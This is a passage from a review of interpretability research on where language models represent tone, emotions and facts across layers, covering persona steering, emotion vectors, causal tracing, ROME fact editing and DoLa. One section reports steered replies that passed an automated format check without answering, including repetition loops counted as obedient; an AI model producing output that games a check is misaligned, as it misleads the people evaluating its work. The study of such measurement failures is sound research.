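Izawa and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on two larger models with different designs. Gemma-3-12B arranges its normalisation differently and mixes two types of attention. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP units. Both have 48 layers.

Neither model had a single clear turning point. In Gemma, steering the attention output raised trait scores at layers 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 (38% to 58% depth). In the Qwen model, the effective layers were 27, 32 and 39 (56%, 67% and 81%), and the best layer varied by trait. Both models still had individual style heads. For example, steering head 2, 7 or 8 in Gemma's layer 24 significantly increased trait scores. The contribution score was a less reliable guide here, since it did not fully match the effects of steering in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

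The researchers suggest that larger models have room to spread a function over more layers. Their data can't confirm this, because both larger models also differ from the smaller ones in design. Testing several sizes of one model family with the same design would separate the effect of size from that of design.

Gemma stayed coherent under steering at many layers, even where trait scores peaked. In Qwen2.5-7B, the loss of coherence depended on the layer, so finding the precise layer matters more there than in Gemma.

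### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined the emotional side of tone in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic study published in April. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about a character feeling each emotion. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 in total.

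They then turned the stories into vectors in three steps:

- They averaged the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
- They averaged over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the mean across the different emotions.
- They removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text, so that the vectors would depend less on features unrelated to emotion.

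Persona vectors come from comparing a model told to show a trait with one told not to. Emotion vectors come from stories about characters, so they represent the concept of an emotion, whoever has it. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't imply that the model feels anything.

The researchers computed vectors at every layer but mostly report results from one about two-thirds of the way up. They say the states around this depth abstractly represent the emotion that influences the words the model is about to produce. When they passed the vectors through the unembedding matrix, the "desperate" vector raised the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised those of "grief" and "lonely".

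The emotion vectors also respond to meaning in text that contains no emotional words. One test varied the dose in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" from safe to dangerous, and the vectors' activity changed with it. This activity was measured at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Its level there predicted its level in the reply, so some of the emotional colouring is already available before the model starts writing.

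Tone can keep changing after it is first set. The emotion vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at the current token, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting signal for the assistant's mood. The model can use attention to retrieve emotions from earlier positions, so it can keep track of them without storing a mood in one place. Because the model works out the relevant emotion again as it goes, looking for a single layer where tone is set may miss part of the process.

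To test for causal effects, the researchers measured the model's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

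Next, they steered the model while it read half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of d points gives the higher-rated side a chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An activity that wins half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% of them after gaining 212 points, and about 15% after losing 303. Across 35 emotions, the more strongly an emotion correlated with preferences, the more steering with it shifted those preferences (r = 0.85).

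These figures provide little evidence about the layer at two-thirds depth, because the researchers steered the preference experiment across a range of middle layers, the ones they had found to matter for this behaviour. The experiment also measured choices between two options rather than the tone of a reply. The researchers confirmed separately that steering with emotion vectors makes the model write text that matches the emotion.

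### The same emotions at different depths

A replication in two smaller models with public weights, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, found part of the same emotional structure, but not at the same depth across models. It compared emotion vectors by valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). At the best layer in each model, the main direction along which the vectors differed correlated with valence at 0.76 and 0.83, close to Claude's 0.81.

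The two models reached those peaks in nearly opposite ways. In Gemma-4-E4B, valence was strong in the early layers and fell sharply towards the late ones, whereas in Apertus-8B it was absent in the early layers and emerged around the middle. A pattern found in one model may therefore not hold in others.

The source of the stories also mattered. The correlation for arousal reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but never exceeded 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. Some disagreements about where a model represents an emotion may therefore come from the texts used to find the vector. The correlations were measured by reading the layers without steering them.

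### Sliders for style

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) turns steering into a writing tool. The tool has Qwen3.5-4B answer a prompt 30 times, averages each answer's states at layer 21, and finds up to three directions along which the answers differ most, rather than starting from a named trait. A second model names these directions, which become sliders next to the draft. The sliders were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness" for an urgent message about a system crash, and "Vivid", "Sensational" and "Atmosphere" for a description of a night market.

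Mallavarapu and Gu chose layer 21 after testing layers 12, 16, 18, 21, 24 and 25 with four prompts, in 72 combinations of layer, prompt and direction. A judge model checked whether each slider produced a visible contrast while the text stayed fluent and on task. Layers 18 to 24 gave the best balance. No layer was best for every prompt and slider, and they warn against treating layer 21 as the best choice in general.

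The tool scales each push to the length of the state it changes, but layers still differed. This suggests that the relative size of the push doesn't fully explain the differences, though the test is too small to establish this. The directions were also recomputed at every layer, so the sliders at layer 12 may have controlled different properties from those at layer 21.

Sixteen people did the same writing tasks with the sliders and with an ordinary chat interface. All of them found the sliders less mentally demanding, and 15 said they would not have thought to request the same changes in a prompt. They were less sure that a slider changed only what its label described, giving this a median rating of 4.5 out of 7, which was not reliably above neutral. A direction taken from a well-chosen layer can still mix several aspects of style.

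### A common depth, or one for each model?

The cleanest comparison is between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, because Izawa and colleagues used the same personas, procedure and judge for both. The turn came at 71% depth in one and 44% in the other, and a gap that large must come from the models. Results for other models span a similar range.

| Model | Property | Relative depth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
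| Llama-3.3-70B | Compassion | 36% | Best steering layer |
| Gemma-3-12B | Personas | 38–58% | Several effective steering layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Six personas | 44% | Turn in direction, steering and ablation |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Compassion | 50% | Best steering layer |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Personas | 56–81% | Several effective steering layers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Emotions | About 67% | Main layer for reading emotion vectors |
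| Qwen2.5-7B | Five of six personas | 71% | Turn in direction, steering and ablation |

Even within one model, tone can appear to be set at different depths depending on the experiment. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the readable part of the states between 38% and 54% depth flattened emotional language, although Sofroniew and colleagues read emotions mainly at two-thirds depth. These results are compatible if the earlier layers help build what the later layer represents, but no experiment has tested this.

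These results therefore share no specific depth for tone, only a broad middle region that extends well into the last third of the layers. Within a single model, different personas can share a layer and even the same few heads, as they mostly do in the two smaller models that Izawa and colleagues studied. But in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best layer depends on the trait.

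## Where are facts retrieved, and when does the answer appear?

Facts are easier to follow through the layers than tone, because many factual prompts have only one correct next word. A researcher can change something inside the model and check whether it still completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", without using a second model to score the output. Most research on recall uses short prompts like this, which give a subject ("The Eiffel Tower") and a relation ("is in the city of") and require the model to supply the attribute ("Paris").

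### From "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris"

The usual account of recall has five steps:

1. Attention in early layers copies information from the first pieces of "Eiffel Tower" to its last token, the first position where the whole name is available.
2. At that last token, MLPs add information associated with the tower. Much of it is irrelevant to the prompt, such as its height or the iron it is made of.
3. Attention carries the relation, "is in the city of", to the last position in the prompt, the final "of".
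4. Attention heads at "of" read from the "Tower" position and extract the attribute that fits the relation.
5. The remaining layers raise the score of "Paris" above those of other cities.

The first two steps take place at "Tower" and the last three at "of", so a layer number alone isn't enough to locate the fact. Halfway through the layers, the state at "Tower" may already contain a lot of information about Paris while the state at "of" contains none.

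Three different claims also tend to get merged when people say that a fact "is in" certain layers:

| Claim about a layer | Meaning for the Eiffel Tower | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| It stores the fact | Its weights link the tower to Paris | Changing the weights |
| It fetches the fact | Its computation on this prompt brings Paris into the residual stream | Restoring, blocking or removing internal states |
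| The fact is readable there | The unembedding gives "Paris" a high score | Vocabulary readouts such as the logit lens |

A layer can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, weights that link the Eiffel Tower to Paris have no effect if the prompt never activates them, and a model can use information that no readout shows.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the states that matter in fetching a fact. It runs the same prompt three times:

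- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record every state.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one clean state back, at one layer and one token position.

The effect of that state is

indirect effect = P(answer, restored run) − P(answer, corrupted run)

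*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses a prompt about the city of the Space Needle, for which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.4, the indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the probability lost to the noise.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the hidden state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring last-layer states at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model's output is computed from them.

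At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. The researchers then restored a clean state but kept the later MLPs at that position fixed at their corrupted outputs. Clean states from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept theirs. This suggests that a low layer's state identifies the subject and the MLPs above it turn that into information about the subject.

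Tracing locates this process only roughly. One layer's MLP often has too small an effect to measure, so researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, which makes it harder to tell which layer is responsible.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Causal tracing changes only activations, so it can't show what the weights store. Meng and colleagues therefore built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a fact by altering one matrix in one MLP. They treat that matrix, W, as a memory that turns an input k, the "key" for a subject, into an output v, the "value" with information about it. To insert a new value, ROME replaces W with

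Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ k)

The key k is the average input that the subject's last token produces when different short texts precede it. The researchers search for an output v that makes the model predict the new answer. C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, which helps the edit avoid changing other memories.

Take keys and values with two numbers each, and let C be the identity matrix. Suppose W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), and its value should change from (2, 0) to (0, 3). Then Λ is (−2, 3), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (3, 1). It turns (1, 0) into (0, 3) and still turns the perpendicular key (0, 1) into (0, 1). But the value for a similar subject with the key (0.8, 0.6) also changes, from (1.6, 0.6) to (0, 3), so editing one landmark's location can also change the location the model gives for others.

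Meng and colleagues measured this with CounterFact, a collection of false statements to insert into a model. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in all but a few cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the statements just as reliably, but the old answer remained more probable for only 40.4% of the similar subjects.

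After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before the edit. The text stayed readable, although 15 volunteers found ROME's output somewhat less fluent than the output of a more constrained form of fine-tuning. Changing one matrix can alter the facts in a reply with little loss of coherence.

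The edits generalised best at layer 18, close to the layers that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that MLPs in the middle layers store facts. They also conjectured that any of these MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit provides little evidence about which MLP stored the original fact.

### Blocking the route to the last token

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the fact gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier ones by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those attention weights zero.

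They tested GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly. They blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information could pass through a neighbouring layer if only one were blocked.

Cutting the last position off from the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and the drop was largest when the cut was in the middle to upper layers. Cutting the last position off from the other words lowered the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position in earlier layers than the information about the subject does, regardless of which comes first in the sentence.

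Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to find the top 50 tokens for the subject's state at that point. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. The share of top tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject grew with depth to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero reduced this share by about 88% on average, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

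In 68.2% of the prompts, the model's answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's contribution to the last position. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so the attention heads do more than copy the top-ranked token from that state. The answer was the top token in MLP outputs at the last position in 31.3% of prompts. The standard account therefore fits most but far from all of these predictions.

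The extraction step also suggests that attention heads, as well as MLPs, store some facts. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head already linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Geva and colleagues found such links in 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The percentages are rough because they estimated the links from token embeddings, which are simpler than the states a head receives.

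The two experiments studied GPT-2, from 2019, and GPT-J, from 2021, neither of which was built for chat. Their findings about these particular models are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the methods, and most newer work on recall starts from these steps.

### A traced fact is not always best edited where it was found

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase, so raising it from 0.02 to 0.95 would score 0.93/0.98, or 95%.

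At layer 6, ROME's default layer in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger traces there. At most other layers it was near zero. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain:

| Information used to predict success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer the researchers edited | 94.7% |
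| Both | 94.8% |

Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation in success for tracing to explain. But a ceiling can't account for the similar results Hase and colleagues got with weaker editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

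This result doesn't directly contradict that of Meng and colleagues, who averaged over many facts and found that the layers with strong traces were also good layers to edit. Hase and colleagues compared individual facts and found that a fact traced to an unusual layer doesn't need to be edited there. In GPT-J, many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing layer 6 changed them easily.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so, so an edit elsewhere can override what the original layers contribute. They still think tracing tells us about retrieval, because it shows where information about the answer is present during a run. Editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer.

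In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied which layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B a subject's state has to pass through before the model can answer. In one of their prompts, "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the subject is Angela Merkel and the answer is "German".

First, they copied the state at Merkel's name from a given layer into all higher layers, so that no later layer could develop it further. In their example, layer 9 was the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German", so they took it as the upper limit. Next, they tested which layers below that limit could be skipped. They sent the name's embedding straight into a higher layer and filled the skipped layers with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. When they jumped to layer 5, the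 model answered "English", so the jump had skipped something necessary. When they jumped to layer 4, the model still answered "German", and it did so again when they added a second jump from layer 4 to layer 8.

For most facts, the shortest path ended in the early to middle layers, needed more than one layer and often skipped layers in between. Most facts also had at least one alternative path, which was longer and ran deeper. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works when it changes a necessary step on the path, even if the layer at that step doesn't hold the fact. This fits the finding that edits succeed at many depths. A direct test would be to edit the same fact at layers on and off its path and see whether edits on the path work better.

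### Recall in newer models

Several studies have repeated the older experiments on newer models. The attribution experiments in *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites in every language model tested. The first is in early MLP and attention layers at the subject's tokens, and the second is in middle-to-late MLP and attention layers at the last token. Meng and colleagues called the first site "middle" layers, although layer 15 of 48 is in the first third, so the two descriptions differ mainly in where early layers end and middle layers begin.

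*Too Late to Recall* also shows how models that accept images can fail to retrieve a stored fact. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the same two sites for recall whether a prompt named the subject or showed a picture of it. Three LLaVA models, which add vision to an existing language model, did not use the early MLPs that their underlying language models rely on for recall. The facts are presumably still in the weights, but a picture of the Eiffel Tower, for example, doesn't seem to produce a state that those early layers can use.

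In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They used three methods at the subject's last token, with 100 correctly answered facts per model. In the first, causal tracing, early MLPs usually had the largest effects in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects.

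The second method restored a clean state but kept one component corrupted, to see how much of the recovery depended on it. The researchers applied it to the layers where each component's effects were most concentrated:

| Model | Recovery lost without attention | Recovery lost without the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

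By this measure, attention mattered least in the models where tracing had found it important. Choe and colleagues suspected that information was bypassing the corrupted attention layer. For their third method, they therefore set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. This time, removing early attention did substantial damage in most Qwen models, and they conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

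The results better support a weaker claim, that Qwen models need early attention to recall facts. Attention also assembles the subject's name at that position. If a model can't combine "Eiffel" with "Tower", its MLPs will receive the wrong key and it won't recall the fact, wherever the weights store it. Choe and colleagues say the difference may come from how models split names into tokens. Models in the same family can also differ. In the third test, Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention, while Llama-3.1-8B depended on early MLPs.

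*From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, September 2026) separates the request for a fact from the fact itself. The researchers asked Qwen-2.5-3B which continent a country is in and examined the model's state at the end of the question. Replacing "Kenya" with "China" changes both the country in the question and the continent the model has to find. To isolate the request, the researchers estimated which directions distinguish the continents and removed them from the difference between the Kenya and China states. They also removed a direction for choosing between items listed in a prompt, and used the remainder as the request direction, r.

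They then changed a state's position along r. If α is its distance from the midpoint between the two countries,

deletion: h − αr

reversal: h − 2αr

If Kenya lies at 3 along the direction and China at −3, deletion moves the Kenya state to 0 and reversal moves it to −3, where China was. Neither edit changes the rest of the state. As a control, the researchers made random changes of the same length. They tested the direction on 24 more pairs of countries and on wordings they had not used to find it.

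The request could be read from early layers, where changing it had no detectable effect on the answer. In the layers that followed, the request grew stronger, and reversing it began to alter both the answer and the continent information that formed in later layers. A readout can therefore find the request several layers before it starts to guide retrieval.

In a second set of experiments, with two countries in each question, Wei and colleagues found that the answer depended less on the request in later layers but still depended on the retrieved content. They call this a handoff. It fits the idea that the model needs the request to find the fact but mostly doesn't need it afterwards.

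The handoff isn't complete or universal, though. In Qwen, the direction for a specific pair of countries still had an effect in late layers. Gemma's request and content stages partly overlapped, and in Llama, changing the request didn't alter the outcome over any sustained range of layers. These results all come from one narrow kind of question.

### DoLa: comparing late and earlier predictions

If the right answer becomes readable only in the upper layers, comparing them with earlier ones might help a model choose it. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, turned this idea into a way of generating text. For every new token, DoLa uses the logit lens to get a prediction from each of several earlier layers and picks the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. It then scores each token by how much its probability has grown:

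score = log(final probability / earlier probability)

After the softmax, each token's new probability is its ratio of final to earlier probability, divided by the sum of these ratios.

Chuang and colleagues use the capital of Washington State as an example. The right answer is Olympia, but Seattle is the better-known city. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Earlier layer | Final layer | Ratio | After DoLa |
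|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 50% | 50% | 1 | 12.5% |
| Olympia | 5% | 30% | 6 | 75% |
| Tacoma | 8% | 8% | 1 | 12.5% |

"Seattle" would have won without the contrast, but "Olympia" wins with it because its probability rose sixfold.

Choosing tokens by ratio alone can also produce nonsense. If "banana" went from 0.00001% to 0.01%, its ratio would be 1,000 and it would be chosen. DoLa therefore considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability, which here means 5%. The same rule keeps easy predictions unchanged. If "the" has a final probability of 95%, no other token can reach the 9.5% threshold, so "the" is chosen whatever its ratio.

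The evidence behind DoLa came from readouts of LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model from 2023. When it answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for the name "Wole Soyinka" and the year 1986 were still changing in the highest layers. Its predictions for words like "was" and for phrases copied from the question settled around the middle layers.

This is compatible with the finding that models fetch facts at the subject's tokens in fairly early layers, because DoLa reads the position where the next word will appear, and the fact has to reach that position first. DoLa's "earlier" layer can also be fairly late in the model. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the best candidate layers in LLaMA-7B always came from the upper half.

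DoLa raised the share of LLaMA-7B's written answers on TruthfulQA that were both true and informative from 26.9% to 40.8%. In a multiple-choice version that measures how much probability the true answers receive, the score rose from 40.6% to 63.8%. The model's score on school mathematics hardly changed, going from 10.8% to 10.5%.

### When right and wrong answers appear together

DoLa depends on the wrong answer becoming readable before the right one. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) checked whether this happens outside the first LLaMA family, using ten models from seven families. They also corrected the multiple-choice scoring. Chuang and colleagues had treated DoLa's raw scores as log-probabilities, which can favour answers because of their length. The correction alone reduced LLaMA-7B's score with DoLa from 64% to 52%.

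The table gives that multiple-choice score for TruthfulQA and the accuracy on FACTOR, a test of choosing the correct continuation of a news text.

| Model | TruthfulQA, normal | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, normal | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 41% | 52% | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 37% | 52% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 49% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 58% | 51% | 69% | 68% |
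| Llama 3 70B | 56% | 56% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 63% | 46% | 82% | 82% |

Only LLaMA-7B gained clearly on both tests. Searching over layer ranges and cut-offs changed this pattern little. Da Silva and colleagues did not repeat the test with written answers because the model used to grade them was no longer available.

The readouts suggest why DoLa fails. In the models examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. Suppose "Seattle", "Olympia" and "Tacoma" all had a probability of 0.1% in the earlier layer of the example above. Dividing their final probabilities by 0.1% would give ratios of 500, 300 and 80, which are in the same proportions as the final probabilities, so "Seattle" would still rank first.

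Da Silva and colleagues conclude that DoLa's assumption that factual knowledge develops gradually is flawed. Their readouts undermine the assumption for the position where the answer appears, but they don't show that the model retrieves the fact suddenly. The model's representation of the subject could still have built up over many layers before attention moved the result to the final position. The cause of the late jump is unknown. In OLMo, a model with published training checkpoints, the jump was already present early in training.

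*Steering off Course* also tests two methods that try to isolate a relation, such as "capital of", from any particular subject. Both start from prompts with solved examples, like "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo". A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the task. A task vector is the whole state at one layer. Adding the function vector to the state for a prompt that contains only "Italy", or replacing that state with the task vector, should make the model answer "Rome".

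Da Silva and colleagues tried this on up to 36 models with 11 tasks, including capitals, antonyms and translation. They searched all layers for the best place to insert the vector and compared the result with the same model's accuracy after seeing five examples. The table gives the share of model–task combinations that passed each threshold.

| Method | More than 50% of five-example accuracy | More than 90% |
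|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

Even with the best settings, function vectors came close to normal performance in only about half the cases. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer.

The number of heads needed also varied. The function vector method is based on the assumption that a few heads carry the relation, and in the original work about ten were enough for GPT-J. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector for capitals had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half the heads in the model. The "capital of" relation in this model therefore seems to be spread across much of the network, rather than located in a single layer or a small group of heads.

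## Can framing change while the answer stays the same?

To show that steering changed only a reply's framing, researchers have to show that the reply takes a new angle on its subject but still makes the same claim. Research on factual recall usually scores a single word, and research on personas usually scores the manner of a whole reply, so neither usually tests both conditions. A few replies in recent steering experiments meet both, but none of the studies below counted how often this happens.

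### Four outcomes of one push

Suppose a researcher wants a model to treat the Great Wall question as an example of a popular myth. She computes a steering vector from replies that debunk myths, adds it at some layer, and has a judge score each reply from 0 to 100 on how strongly it uses the myth framing. The replies and scores below are invented.

| Outcome | Reply | Myth-frame score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
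| Same answer, same framing | "No. The Wall is far too narrow to see from the Moon." | 5 | No |
| Same answer, new framing | "This is one of the most stubborn myths about China. Nobody can see the Wall from the Moon." | 90 | No |
| New answer | "People love to call this a myth, but the Wall really is visible from the Moon." | 90 | Yes |
| No answer | "Myths about the Great Wall have travelled round the world for centuries." | 90 | None |

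Three of the replies get the same high score, but only one is what the researcher wanted. A relevance score might detect the evasion, but neither a relevance score nor a coherence score would detect the false "yes". She needs to label the frame and the answer of every reply separately.

Checking whether steering changed the model's answer requires its reply without steering. If the correct answer is "no" but the model says "yes" both with and without steering, its answer is wrong but unchanged. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether steering changed the answer.

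### Passing a format test without answering

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, came across several of these outcomes while studying conflicts between a developer's standing instructions and a user's request. They used small programs to check whether each reply followed the developer or the user. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only about 10% of conflicts.

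The researchers tried to raise that share by steering at layer 12 of 32 (38% depth). They used four conflicts: JSON (a data format) or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, present or past tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word. For each conflict, they trained a probe to predict from the model's state which option it would produce, then averaged the four probe directions into one steering vector. Three of their examples show that steering along this vector can affect the answer in very different ways.

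| Question | Reply before the push | Reply after the push | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is machine learning? | A short definition in JSON | A similar definition in a more elaborate JSON structure | Essentially none |
| How does photosynthesis work? | "Greetings", then about 400 words of explanation | "Hello", a remark that it can't engage in conversation, then a shorter explanation | Mostly kept, but vaguer |
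| How can I save money on a tight budget? | Advice written in the past tense | A series of statements about things the reader will be unable to do | Lost |

In the photosynthesis reply, plants make food from carbon dioxide and "liquids" instead of the expected "water". The researchers wanted to change only the first word. An opening word can influence the text after it, as happened with last-layer vectors in mathematics, but here the push also continued throughout the reply.

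The budget reply shows how a model can pass a test without answering the question. The developer had asked for the present tense and the user for the past. At a strength of 5, the reply began "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money" and continued similarly. The checking program looked for past-tense verbs and classified any reply without them as present tense, so this future-tense reply passed. Balp-Straffon and colleagues blame both the program and the size of the push, and say that weaker pushes produced faithful present-tense answers more reliably.

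A worse case came from a different vector, trained on all the conflicts together. At one setting, the programs counted 27.6% of replies as obeying the developer, but 98.3% of all replies were repetition loops. Of the 768 replies at that setting, about 212 counted as obedient and only about 13 were not loops, so at least 199 of the apparent successes were loops.

To deal with this, the researchers labelled the quality of each reply by a set of rules and reported

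genuine compliance = genuine replies that obey the developer / all genuine replies

With the averaged vector at a strength of 7, genuine compliance, the share of unbroken replies that obeyed, rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. Excluding broken replies is sensible, but the percentage doesn't show how many there were. If 755 of 768 replies were loops and 10 of the other 13 obeyed, genuine compliance would be 77%. The rules also don't check whether the claims in a reply are true, so the reported gain shows only that more of the readable replies obeyed, and the effect on the answers is unknown.

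### Shorter replies with missing claims

A request for brevity can change an answer's emphasis by causing the model to leave out some claims, even when every remaining sentence is true. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) derived a conciseness vector from 540 pairs of prompts, with a request such as "Be concise" added to one prompt in each pair. They tested the vector in two Llama and two Qwen models on 70 open-ended questions from *CLaS-Bench*.

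Their measure of brevity is

brevity = 1 − min(steered length / normal length, 1)

A judge model also gave each reply a single rating for relevance and coherence, and the final score was the harmonic mean of that rating and brevity. If a reply shrinks from 200 tokens to 50 and stays fully relevant and coherent, its brevity is 0.75 and its final score is 0.86. A one-token "Yes" to the Great Wall question, in place of a 200-token reply, would have a brevity of 0.995 and a final score of almost 1 if the judge considered it relevant. The judge's instructions contain nothing about truth, so a short false answer can beat a longer true one.

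Two replies that the researchers present as successes show the difference between shortening an answer and losing part of it. Llama-3.1-8B's reply to a question about how to be more productive when working from home was "Set boundaries: Work in a quiet space, avoid distractions," which is thin but answers the question. In another test, the researchers added the conciseness vector and one for German, then asked how vaccines protect people and what herd immunity is. The German reply says, in translation, that vaccines protect against infections and that no infection means no illness or pain. It does not explain herd immunity, and it contains grammatical errors.

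Conciseness worked best at the second of the four layers tested in each model, except in Qwen2.5-32B, where the third did slightly better. The researchers used the second layer, at 44–46% depth, throughout. Language worked best at the first layer tested, at 19–21% depth, and scored near zero at the last layer at every strength.

Kang and colleagues tried the same five strengths at every layer of a model, using vectors of length 1. Equal length doesn't mean equal relative strength, so the apparent difference in what layers do at different depths comes from a comparison with the same weakness as the one in *CLaS-Bench*.

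Kang and colleagues steered for a new language and brevity at once, each at its preferred layer. The average score across the target languages was generally lower than when they asked for both in the prompt. They note that the language and conciseness vectors overlap slightly, which might make them interfere. However, the overlap appears in late layers and they added both vectors in the first half of the model, so the overlap doesn't explain much by itself. Results also varied considerably between languages.

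### Literary manner and impossible events

The clearest attempt to steer the manner of a text separately from its content comes from fiction. Vechtomova, French and colleagues, in *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, wanted Llama 3.1 8B to write stories in which ordinary things seem strange, in the spirit of the film-makers Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch. They built two kinds of vector:

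- The literary vector comes from 60 pairs of passages, where one passage describes a scene plainly and the other makes it literary and strange.
- The impossible-event vectors come from pairs in which both passages are equally literary, but something impossible happens in only one, such as a letter from a dead person changing its content.

All the vectors had length 1, and the researchers let each push fade while the model wrote, because a constant one led to repetition:

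strength at token t = α × ½(1 + cos(πt/200)), and zero from token 200 onward

An α that starts at 6 therefore falls to 3 by token 100 and is zero for the second half of a 400-token story.

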